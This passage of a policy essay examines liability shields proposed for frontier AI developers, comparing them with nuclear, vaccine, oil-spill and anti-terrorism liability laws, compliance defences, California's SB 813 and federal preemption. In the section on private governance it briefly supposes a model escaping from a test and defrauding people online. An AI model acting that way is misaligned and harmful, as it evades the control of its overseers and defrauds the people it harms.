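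The harm in these cases was also small compared with a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. A developer whose model had done $5 billion of damage would have much more to lose by admitting that it had seen a warning weeks earlier. It might say nothing until a court ordered it to hand over its files, and a court might never do so if the developer were immune from negligence claims.

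## Limits granted in exchange for duties: nuclear power, vaccines and oil

SB 3444 and the RISE Act would both have protected developers from lawsuits in return for publishing documents. Congress limited the public's right to sue in earlier laws on nuclear power, vaccines and oil, but the public received much more in return.

The idea of limiting liability in exchange for duties goes back at least to workers' compensation. In the 1910s most American states stopped injured workers from suing their employers and made employers pay fixed benefits for accidents at work, whoever was at fault. The Supreme Court upheld New York's version in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), but doubted that a state could abolish the right to sue without putting something adequate in its place.

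A bargain of this kind can leave victims better off even if it caps what they receive. Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm and the victims have a 40 per cent chance of winning in court. Their claims are worth $2 billion on average, before legal costs. A fund that paid them $3 billion without asking who was careless would leave them $1 billion better off. But if the law capped damages at $3 billion and still required victims to prove negligence, their claims would be worth only $1.2 billion.

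### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run nuclear reactors, but insurers would not sell them enough cover for a major accident. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless their liability was limited, according to a draft history attached to Hanson (2021), *Response Sheet*. General Electric was among those that testified. Christopher Hanson reviewed the draft as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

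The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Operators bought $60 million of private insurance, the most available, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million.

Operators have since taken over the government's share for large reactors. In 1975 Congress required them to contribute after an accident at any operator's plant, and by 1982 these contributions were large enough to replace the federal money. Under the current figures in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, if an accident did $10 billion of harm, the site's private insurance would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all 95 participating reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor.

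Operators can owe at most about $158 million per reactor this way, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if claims exceed the fund. Across all reactors, these payments and the site's own insurance total about $16.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Operators could spread their payments over several years. Under the annual limit set in 2018, about $20.5 million per reactor, they could take almost five years to pay $100 million for one reactor.

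The public received a simpler way to claim as well as a promise of money. The operator's cover extends to everyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed and supplied the plant, so victims can claim from the operator without working out who made the mistake. Since 1966 the Act has also provided for a waiver of defences if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator then can't argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. Victims need to prove only their injury and loss, and that the radioactive release caused them.

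In return, nuclear operators' liability stays capped even if they were grossly negligent. Households can't insure themselves against losses above the cap, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The bargain's main test came on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers were ready to help. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Some families returned money they hadn't spent. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

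The waiver of defences did not work as well. The NRC ruled in its *Determination* (1980) that the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because too little radiation had left the site, so the operator kept its ordinary defences. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked for the opposite ruling in July 1979 and received a written refusal more than 21 years later, according to its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*. *Abolishing the "Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence" Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, a law journal article that examined the accident, argued that victims should get the waiver without any such ruling.

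The threshold matters less now that almost every state has adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents. But most federal courts have held that an operator meets its duty if it keeps exposure within federal radiation limits, so victims outside the waiver may have to prove that they received more than the permitted dose. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on Three Mile Island. ELR's *In re TMI* (1995) reports that a federal appeals court let them seek punitive damages. Their claims later failed because they lacked evidence that radiation had made them ill.

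Payments after the Three Mile Island accident came to only about half of the $140 million in private insurance available for the plant, so they did not reach the liability limit, but a worse accident might. In their licence applications, American operators estimated that the most severe accidents would cost people and businesses outside the plant between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion. At the top of that range, the $16.3 billion fund would cover about 29% of victims' losses. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, although the NRC considers a similar accident unlikely in the United States.

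Congress has promised to consider further help if the fund runs out, but it has not set aside any money. The Supreme Court still relied on that promise, along with the guaranteed fund and the waiver of defences, when it found in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) that the Act was a reasonably just substitute for the lawsuits it limited.

Economists treat the ceiling as a subsidy, because operators would otherwise have to pay for the harm above it or insure against it. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that figure to $2.3 million in 1998. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

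The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. The worst accident in the operators' applications would exceed the fund by about $40 billion. The ceiling is worth $4 million a year to each reactor's operator if the chance of that accident is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, but only $40,000 a year if the chance is one in a million.

Congress has shown little interest in reconsidering the bargain. The NRC recommended extending the Act for ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were about to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

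### Vaccines

In the early 1980s parents began to sue the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they believed it had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the makers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

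The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 offered something to manufacturers, paediatricians and the parents of injured children. Manufacturers and paediatricians wanted protection from lawsuits so that the vaccine supply would continue, and parents wanted compensation without years in court.

Under the Act, a family first brings its claim against the government instead of the manufacturer. A specialist judicial officer called a special master decides the claim, and the family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the stated time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the family must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

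A tax on each dose pays for the programme. According to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs it, the tax is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Families can recover medical costs and lost wages, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. The programme also pays their lawyers, usually even when the claim fails.

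A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act bars claims over unavoidable side effects if the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. For 25 years it was unclear whether families could still sue over a vaccine's design. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP vaccination in 1992. Her parents claimed compensation in 1995 and lost more than seven years later. They then sued Wyeth, arguing that it could have sold a vaccine with a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design, though families can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning.

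Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make sure manufacturers improved their designs. Experience only weakly supports her worry. Manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough component with a milder one in the 1990s, when the Act already gave them some protection. But Japan had used the milder component since 1981, and American manufacturers didn't yet know that courts would dismiss every design claim.

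HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 petitions with the programme from 1988 to 1 August 2026. The programme had found 13,310 of them eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360, and spent about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. About 60 per cent of the compensation came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the programme pays many claims that might have failed in an ordinary court.

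The overall dismissal rate makes the programme look harsher than it now is. Almost a third of all dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after the court rejected test cases claiming that vaccines cause autism. The programme compensated about 85 per cent of the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman (2025), *Report from the Department of Justice*.

Decisions take two to three years on average, which is longer than Congress intended, although the Act lets families withdraw and sue after 240 days without one. The $250,000 limits have not changed since 1986, when that sum was worth roughly three times as much as it is now.

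A compensation fund can be worth little to victims who have lost nearly all their right to sue. Congress lets people harmed by emergency medical products, including Covid-19 vaccines during the pandemic, sue the makers only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. They can apply to a separate compensation programme, but they generally have to claim within a year, and the programme doesn't pay their lawyers. By 1 June 2026 it had denied 7,855 claims and paid 90, with another 6,756 under or awaiting review, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some of the denied claims lacked the required medical records, so the figures don't show that every claim was good.

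### Oil

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. While Congress was writing a new oil spill law, shipowners and oil companies asked for insurable limits on their liability, and coastal states wanted to keep the power to impose tougher rules. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 satisfied both by capping liability under the federal Act and leaving state law in place.

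Under the Act, victims of a spill don't have to prove carelessness. The operator of an offshore well must pay the whole cost of cleanup. It must also pay for other damages, such as lost fishing income and harm to wildlife, up to a cap that was originally $75 million. The cap doesn't apply to claims for injury or death, which fall under other laws. Operators must prove in advance that they can pay a minimum amount. A fund financed mainly by a tax on oil covers some claims above the cap.

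An operator can easily lose the cap. Gross negligence or wilful misconduct will remove it, and so will breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule if the breach caused the spill. Breaches by the operator's contractors count too. The operator can also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or refusing to help with the clean-up.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. After pressure from the White House, BP agreed within two months to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs. In October it formally waived the $75 million cap. It would have lost the cap anyway, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion. Much of that was for clean-up and penalties, which the cap had never covered,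 but payments to businesses, residents and governments still came to many times the cap.

These victims were paid partly because BP was wealthy. A small company would have gone bankrupt long before paying $20 billion. After the spill, some senators tried to raise the cap to $10 billion. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska blocked the bill, arguing that under it only the largest companies could afford to drill offshore. The cap has since risen only with inflation, to about $168 million.

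### Anti-terrorism products

After the September 2001 attacks, companies that made security products feared that victims of the next attack would sue them if a scanner or barrier failed. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits such claims, but a company has to apply to the Department of Homeland Security first. The department examines whether the product works and decides how much liability insurance the company must carry. If terrorists then attack, the company's liability is capped at that amount, and victims can't win punitive damages.

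If a product passes a stricter review, the company is also presumed to have a complete defence. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud or wilful misconduct in what it told the department.

No court has decided a victim's claim under the Act. The closest case followed the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, when a gunman firing from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 58 concertgoers that night. MGM argued that the Act protected it because the department had certified its security contractor's services. The parties settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on that argument.

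### What each industry gave in return

The table compares these laws with the Illinois AI bill.

| Law | Ceiling or full bar | Source of compensation | Licensing or review beforehand | Conduct that forfeits protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Ceiling of about $16.3 billion per accident | Private insurance, then contributions from all operators | The NRC licenses and inspects each reactor | None, not even gross negligence |
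| Vaccine Injury Act | Full bar on claims over a vaccine's design | A fund financed by a tax on each dose | The Food and Drug Administration licenses each vaccine | Faulty manufacture or inadequate warnings allow a suit |
| Oil Pollution Act, offshore wells | Ceiling of about $168 million, not counting clean-up | The operator, then a fund financed mainly by a tax on oil | The government issues drilling permits and inspects rigs | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breach of a federal safety rule, or failure to report or help |
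| SAFETY Act | Ceiling at the required insurance, and a possible full defence | The company's insurance | The government reviews each product | Fraud or wilful misconduct in the application removes the full defence |
| SB 3444 | Full bar on negligence and strict liability claims for critical harm | None | None required, though one optional route involved federal testing with no pass mark | Recklessness or intent, or failure to meet the disclosure conditions |

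SB 3444 denied protection to reckless developers, while Price-Anderson protects even reckless operators. Otherwise, the bill gave victims much less than the older laws, with no fund, no compulsory insurance and no official approval of models. Vaccine and oil spill victims don't have to prove even negligence, but victims of an AI catastrophe in Illinois would have had to prove recklessness.

### The case for an AI bargain

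The best argument for giving AI developers a similar bargain is that ordinary law might compensate the victims of a catastrophe poorly. A compensation fund could pay them within months, and it would help most where negligence claims are weakest, such as when nobody foresaw the harm. Developers' costs would be predictable, which might keep them from withdrawing useful services the way vaccine makers withdrew vaccines.

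Victims of careless testing, who have stronger claims, would gain less. To address this, a legislature could let them take money from the fund at once and sue the developer for the rest if it broke a safety rule, much as the Oil Pollution Act does.

The lack of an insurance pool for AI catastrophes is a smaller obstacle than it appears. In 1957, insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident, and most of the $16.3 billion available today exists because Congress ordered reactor operators to contribute. If five frontier developers had to split $15 billion equally after an accident, each would owe $3 billion, or less than 5 per cent of the annualised revenue reported for Anthropic in August 2026. Because they would pay only after an accident, nobody would need to calculate a premium in advance.

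A pool of five would be fragile, though. If the accident bankrupted the developer responsible, a fifth of the money would disappear, whereas losing one reactor out of 95 would hardly affect the nuclear fund. Public anger might also reduce the other developers' income just when they had to pay. It would also be hard to decide who should belong to the pool, because a new company can become one of the leading developers within a few years.

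A more serious difference is that American AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model. A nuclear operator that neglects safety risks losing its licence, so it still has a reason to be careful when a liability cap makes lawsuits less of a threat. Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits, but the auditors can't block a release. A bargain that capped liability now would therefore remove some of the pressure to be careful, and no regulator would be able to replace it.

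Regulators also have no agreed way to measure the risk from AI. Nuclear engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and use these figures to calculate the chance of a meltdown. The draft report to Congress puts the chance of core damage at one or more American reactors at about 5 per cent over ten years. Such figures can be badly wrong, but they give Congress a basis for setting a liability ceiling. Tran argues that AI is harder to assess because a single general-purpose technology can cause anything from one false accusation to an attack on infrastructure in several countries. Without an estimate of the risk, a legislature can't tell whether a $20 billion ceiling would cover nearly every accident or only a small part of the likely harm.

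Harm from a third party's misuse of AI may be hard to trace to a particular model. The nuclear fund covers sabotage and theft, so a criminal's involvement needn't rule out compensation, but radiation can usually be traced to a particular plant. If a terrorist asked three models for help and also read published papers, victims might never be able to show which model, if any, made the attack possible.

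The vaccine table suggests a partial solution. An AI fund could presume that a model contributed if the attacker's records showed that it had answered certain kinds of question, and the developers could divide the cost among themselves. A developer would sometimes have to pay for an attack that would have happened anyway. The presumption also wouldn't work if the attacker had run an open-weight model on his own computer and destroyed the records.

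### The missing comparison

We can't tell whether the American nuclear industry needed a liability limit, because nobody has observed it without Price-Anderson. The claim that it did comes mainly from companies that benefit from the limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), the industry's trade association, told the Department of Energy that contractors would be much less likely to take part without protection, and the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told it that most contractors couldn't risk the potential liability. These groups may be right, but they have an incentive to defend the limit whether or not the industry needs it.

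The Act's authority to cover new reactors lapsed for a time between 2002 and 2005. The lapse was a poor test of the Act's effects because existing plants kept their cover and no company was ordering a new reactor.

Other countries provide some evidence that a ceiling isn't essential. Germany and Japan had private nuclear industries for decades while their laws put no limit on what an operator could owe. But neither country shows how a company behaves when it expects to pay for all the damage it causes. After Fukushima, the Japanese government rescued the plant's owner with public money, and investors may have expected such a rescue even before the accident. Both countries also protected the operators' suppliers from most claims.

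The other industries have the same gap in their records. Vaccine makers left the market before 1986, so it is reasonable to think the Act helped keep the rest. But the Act both protected manufacturers and created the compensation fund, and governments kept buying vaccines in large quantities throughout. Nobody can say whether the fund alone would have reduced lawsuits enough to keep manufacturers in business. In the oil industry, BP's disaster happened under a low cap, but the company faced unlimited clean-up costs and could lose the cap by breaking a safety rule. We can't know whether BP would have drilled more carefully if Congress had never set a cap.

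## Whether following safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits

BP had government permits for the well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and it still had to pay for the damage. It had also broken safety rules, but even a company that obeys every rule can be sued. Many companies consider this unfair. They argue that if a regulator has decided what precautions an activity needs and a company has taken them, a jury shouldn't decide after an accident that the company should have done more. A law that adopts this view gives companies a compliance defence.

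The argument for protecting companies that follow safety rules has some force. A regulator can consider everyone an activity affects, including those who benefit, while a jury sees one injured person. The jury also knows that the accident happened, so the danger may look more obvious than it did beforehand. Juries in two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same design. Protection would also give companies another reason to follow the rules.

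All this assumes that the rules already require every precaution worth taking. Suppose a rule makes the developer in the earlier examples build its isolated cluster, which leaves a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a $20 billion accident. One of its engineers then finds a fault in the test software that the regulator does not know about. Fixing it would cost $5 million a year and cut the chance to 0.4 per cent, preventing $20 million of expected harm a year. With a compliance defence, fixing the fault would not reduce the damages the developer expects to pay. Under negligence law, a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have fixed it, so a developer able to pay the damages would save at least $20 million a year in expected payments by doing so.

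American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, which a jury can reject. Michigan went further in the mid-1990s, when it barred most lawsuits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx, but Michigan's law stopped most patients there from suing. The state repealed the law in 2023.

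### Rules before an accident and lawsuits after it

Steven Shavell, the economist who analysed judgment-proof companies, also compared safety rules with lawsuits. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four things that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

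Lawsuits have an advantage over safety rules when companies know more than regulators about the dangers they create and the cost of reducing them. A company that expects to pay damages will use that knowledge to decide what precautions to take, while a regulator writing rules may have to guess. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, because developers run the tests, see the failures first and understand their own safeguards better than any state agency does. A regulator can demand documents from developers, but it has to know which information to request.

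Safety rules work better than lawsuits when a company couldn't pay for the harm, as with poorer developers and the very largest disasters. They also work better when a company would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. For example, victims of an AI-assisted hack may never find out that a model was involved, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the model's developer little reason to be careful.

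Shavell thought that liability generally costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with harm that happens, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. AI may be an exception, because supervising half a dozen developers is cheap compared with the harm at stake, and lawsuits are expensive. Dean Ball reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the vaccine compensation programme.

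Shavell favoured using both safety rules and lawsuits. Rules guarantee some care from companies that lawsuits wouldn't deter, and lawsuits give companies a reason to take sensible precautions that regulators haven't thought of. He argued that compliance shouldn't automatically excuse a company, because companies would then do no more than the rules require. He also opposed automatic liability for every breach, because a general rule can be wrong for an unusual company.

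Shavell also found that a regulator can set somewhat lower standards when liability supplements them. If legislators wrote existing rules as a minimum, expecting the threat of lawsuits to encourage further care, adding a compliance defence would make that minimum the most the law requires.

### How thorough a review has to be

Federal law already protects some companies from lawsuits over products that have passed a government review. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation. The FDA had approved the device before it went on sale, after a review that required the agency to weigh benefits against risks. These reviews took an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Riegel's family couldn't sue over the catheter's design or label.

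Congress had barred states from imposing any "requirement" on a medical device that differed from federal requirements. The Court held that a legal duty enforced through damages is a requirement, even if no state legislature enacted it.

The Court had reached a different result under the same statute in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a failed pacemaker. The FDA had let that device onto the market after a much quicker kind of review, which averaged 20 hours and in which the agency mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to an older one. The patient could sue because the agency had never really decided that the design was safe.

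Even a thorough review does not always block lawsuits, although these two cases suggest that it would. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery. The FDA had approved both the drug and its label, and it reviews new drugs at least as closely as devices. The Supreme Court still let her keep an award of more than $6 million.

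Congress had written no clause for drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court also said that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does, especially once new risks emerge after approval, and that lawsuits uncover dangers the agency has missed. The maker of an approved device, by contrast, generally can't change the design without going back to the FDA. Medtronic therefore won partly because the FDA had reviewed its device thoroughly, but also because Congress had chosen to displace state requirements and the company had little freedom to improve the device on its own.

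### What the frontier AI laws require

Unlike Medtronic, a frontier developer does not need an American agency's approval before releasing a model, and it can strengthen its safeguards whenever it likes. State laws mostly require it to describe what it is doing.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies the Californian law but adds a yearly independent audit, according to a July 2026 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

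| Law | Main duties | Outside check | Required level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | None before release | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | None before release | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with a framework updated every year | Annual audit of whether the developer has substantially complied | The same |

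None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must meet. Auditors in Illinois must examine the developer's internal controls, describe any material departures from the law and recommend improvements. A developer that followed an undemanding framework could get a clean audit even if its model was dangerous.

Earlier versions of both laws were stricter. The Assembly committee notes that one draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, and EPIC, a privacy group, reports that several testing and safety requirements were removed before the law passed. The bill that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

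The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, at the revenue rate reported in August 2026. Victims can't collect these penalties, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't affect their ordinary claims, and the committee's summary of SB 315 lists no protection from lawsuits.

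A compliance defence based on these laws would let each developer write the standard that courts judge it by. Courts have long refused to give even a whole industry that power. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tugs carried such radios, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

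Stronger rules, such as licensing for frontier models, would make a compliance defence easier to justify, but examples from other industries suggest that they wouldn't make one necessary. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, with the power to block or reverse a release. He compared AI with "cars, airplanes, or drugs". In all three of those industries, manufacturers generally remain liable even after the government has set safety standards or approved the product. Federal law expressly states that meeting a car safety standard doesn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. Congress passed the 1994 aviation law because government certification hadn't stopped people from suing aircraft makers. Wyeth lost its case even though its drug had been approved.

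### California's certification bill

California's SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have offered a much more generous trade. It would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Under what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", a certificate held at the time of the harm would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

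This protection was wider than SB 3444's because it covered injuries of any size, included reckless conduct, and extended to businesses that used a certified model. But a developer had to satisfy an outside organisation, while under SB 3444 it could qualify by publishing its own documents.

Fathom sponsored the bill and told legislators that it was one of only a few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier. Ball, who helped develop the idea, was a fellow at Fathom when he made the fullest case for it.

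#### The case for private governance

Ball objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model, but he doesn't think they should avoid liability for their own accidents. He writes that OpenAI likely should face a lawsuit if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people online.

Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. A swindler's victims can't sue the phone company, even though the swindler needed a phone to cheat them. Companies that supply such basic technologies have strong protection from lawsuits over misuse because the possible misuses are endless. Congress and the states regulate these companies closely instead. Ball thinks holding a developer responsible for every foreseeable misuse of machine intelligence would be like making it pay for everything people do with their minds.

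The comparison with a phone company is only partly convincing, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them, while a phone company doesn't listen to calls and block the criminal ones. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for a foreseeable misuse.

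Ball has better arguments about how courts work. Most cases settle, so judges get few chances to explain what reasonable care requires. When a case reaches trial, jurors with no expertise may set the first real standard for AI safety, based on whatever facts come before them. Lawyers also pursue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If it injured an American, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, whoever was at fault. Developers of open-weight models might always look careless, because a company that keeps control of its model can do more to protect it.

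Ball therefore proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and that developers choose which one to join. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, members could not be sued over other people's misuse of their AI unless the members had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He expects competition to keep the standards practical and to encourage new methods of inspection, including some that use AI.

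Developers might pick the least demanding certifying body. To discourage this, Ball would have the government revoke the licence of a negligent body, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Ball acknowledges that this power is "a blunt instrument". The government might be reluctant to use it, since it would punish careful companies along with the one that caused the trouble.

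#### The objections

SB 813 as introduced protected far more conduct than Ball's proposal, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee focused on that difference. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The attorney general could take away the certifier's designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

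Such a company would also have good reason not to look for problems, because if it never examined its certified model, it could hardly have caused harm intentionally. The committee expected developers to do enough to get their certificate and then stop, even though new dangers can emerge after a model goes on sale.

The committee also doubted that the certifiers would be strict, because they would compete for business from the companies they judged. The bill had them audit their own independence from the industry and report the result to the attorney general, whose office had few other ways to monitor them. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the defence would hold until a model lost its certificate, so a developer could know for weeks that its certifier was withdrawing approval and still be immune for an accident the day before the certificate was withdrawn.

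Lawyers who represent consumers argued that private standards didn't need special legal force because courts could already consider whether a company had met a good one. Meeting a demanding standard would help the company persuade a jury, and victims could still show why a standard was too weak.

The technology industry also opposed the bill, even though its companies stood to gain near-total protection from injury claims. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the certifiers would exclude industry. TechNet preferred established international standards bodies. Both groups apparently thought the burdens of certification might outweigh the protection, which suggests they found ordinary liability tolerable.

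#### How the protection disappeared

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Businesses that only used the model lost their protection. Victims could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so the presumption disadvantaged them very little.

The bill stalled after the Senate Appropriations Committee considered this version in May. That autumn, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would bring back a revised bill with a different type of legal protection. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that sets up a state commission and keeps certification but no longer mentions a presumption.

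| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit in court | What happens to victims of a careless developer that has one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | They lose |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care | They can win by producing contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | None mentioned | They can win under ordinary law |
| September 2026 | Relevant evidence | They can win, and the court also considers the audit |

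The official analyses explain only the first of these changes, which addressed the Judiciary Committee's concerns. The floor analysis gives no reason for dropping the presumption, and its cost estimate still refers to the presumption. An Assembly committee amendment added the later clause on audits in July 2026, as one of several meant to address "further stakeholder feedback". The clause closely resembles what the consumers' lawyers had asked for 15 months earlier, so their request may have prompted it, but no document confirms this.

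In January TechNet objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Developers did have much less reason to volunteer for certification once a certificate no longer protected them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the successive versions, shows that the state commission had also been removed from the bill. Under the official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, which the Act calls independent verification organisations. Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Nobody needs an audit to release a model in California, and failure to meet a standard under the Act doesn't by itself make a company liable.

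In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place according to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't mention whether the developer passed the audit, so a developer could tell the jury that it had commissioned one, and the victims would want the jury to see what the auditor found.

This leaves the law much as it was. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) advises companies that an audit can help reduce their liability. A favourable audit can, but one that found a flaw the developer then ignored would help victims' case against the developer, so cautious lawyers may advise against voluntary audits. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois, avoid this problem because the developer can't choose to remain ignorant.

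California may soon demand more. According to Mondaq, nine days after signing the bill, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

### Federal preemption as a liability limit

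Congress could limit AI liability much more effectively than any state. After a nationwide accident, an Illinois immunity law could bar only a small share of the claims, while a federal law could bar all of them. A federal law might do this even without mentioning lawsuits, depending on how courts interpret its clause displacing state law.

A clause that overrides state "requirements" can block negligence claims, as it did in Riegel's case, but other wording may not. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. Federal boating law overrode any state "law or regulation" on equipment safety, but the Supreme Court read this phrase to mean rules made by legislatures and agencies, so he could sue. A ban on state AI "requirements" could therefore block victims' claims, while a ban on state AI "laws and regulations" might affect only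 statutes like SB 53.

Congress can make its intention clearer with a savings clause, which states that the new law leaves certain claims in place, but courts may still block those claims. The car safety law had such a clause when Alexis Geier, injured in a crash, sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court reasoned that holding Honda liable for its choice would undermine that policy. Similarly, if a federal AI agency let developers choose between, say, monitoring users and restricting access, victims might be unable to argue that a developer should have chosen the other safeguard.

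Courts are more reluctant to find that Congress has left victims without any legal remedy. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium pursue punitive damages under state law, even though the federal government alone regulated nuclear safety. The Court doubted that Congress would have taken away every remedy without saying so.

The White House published recommendations for a national AI law in March 2026. It wants Congress to override burdensome state AI laws while leaving states free to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. It also recommends barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

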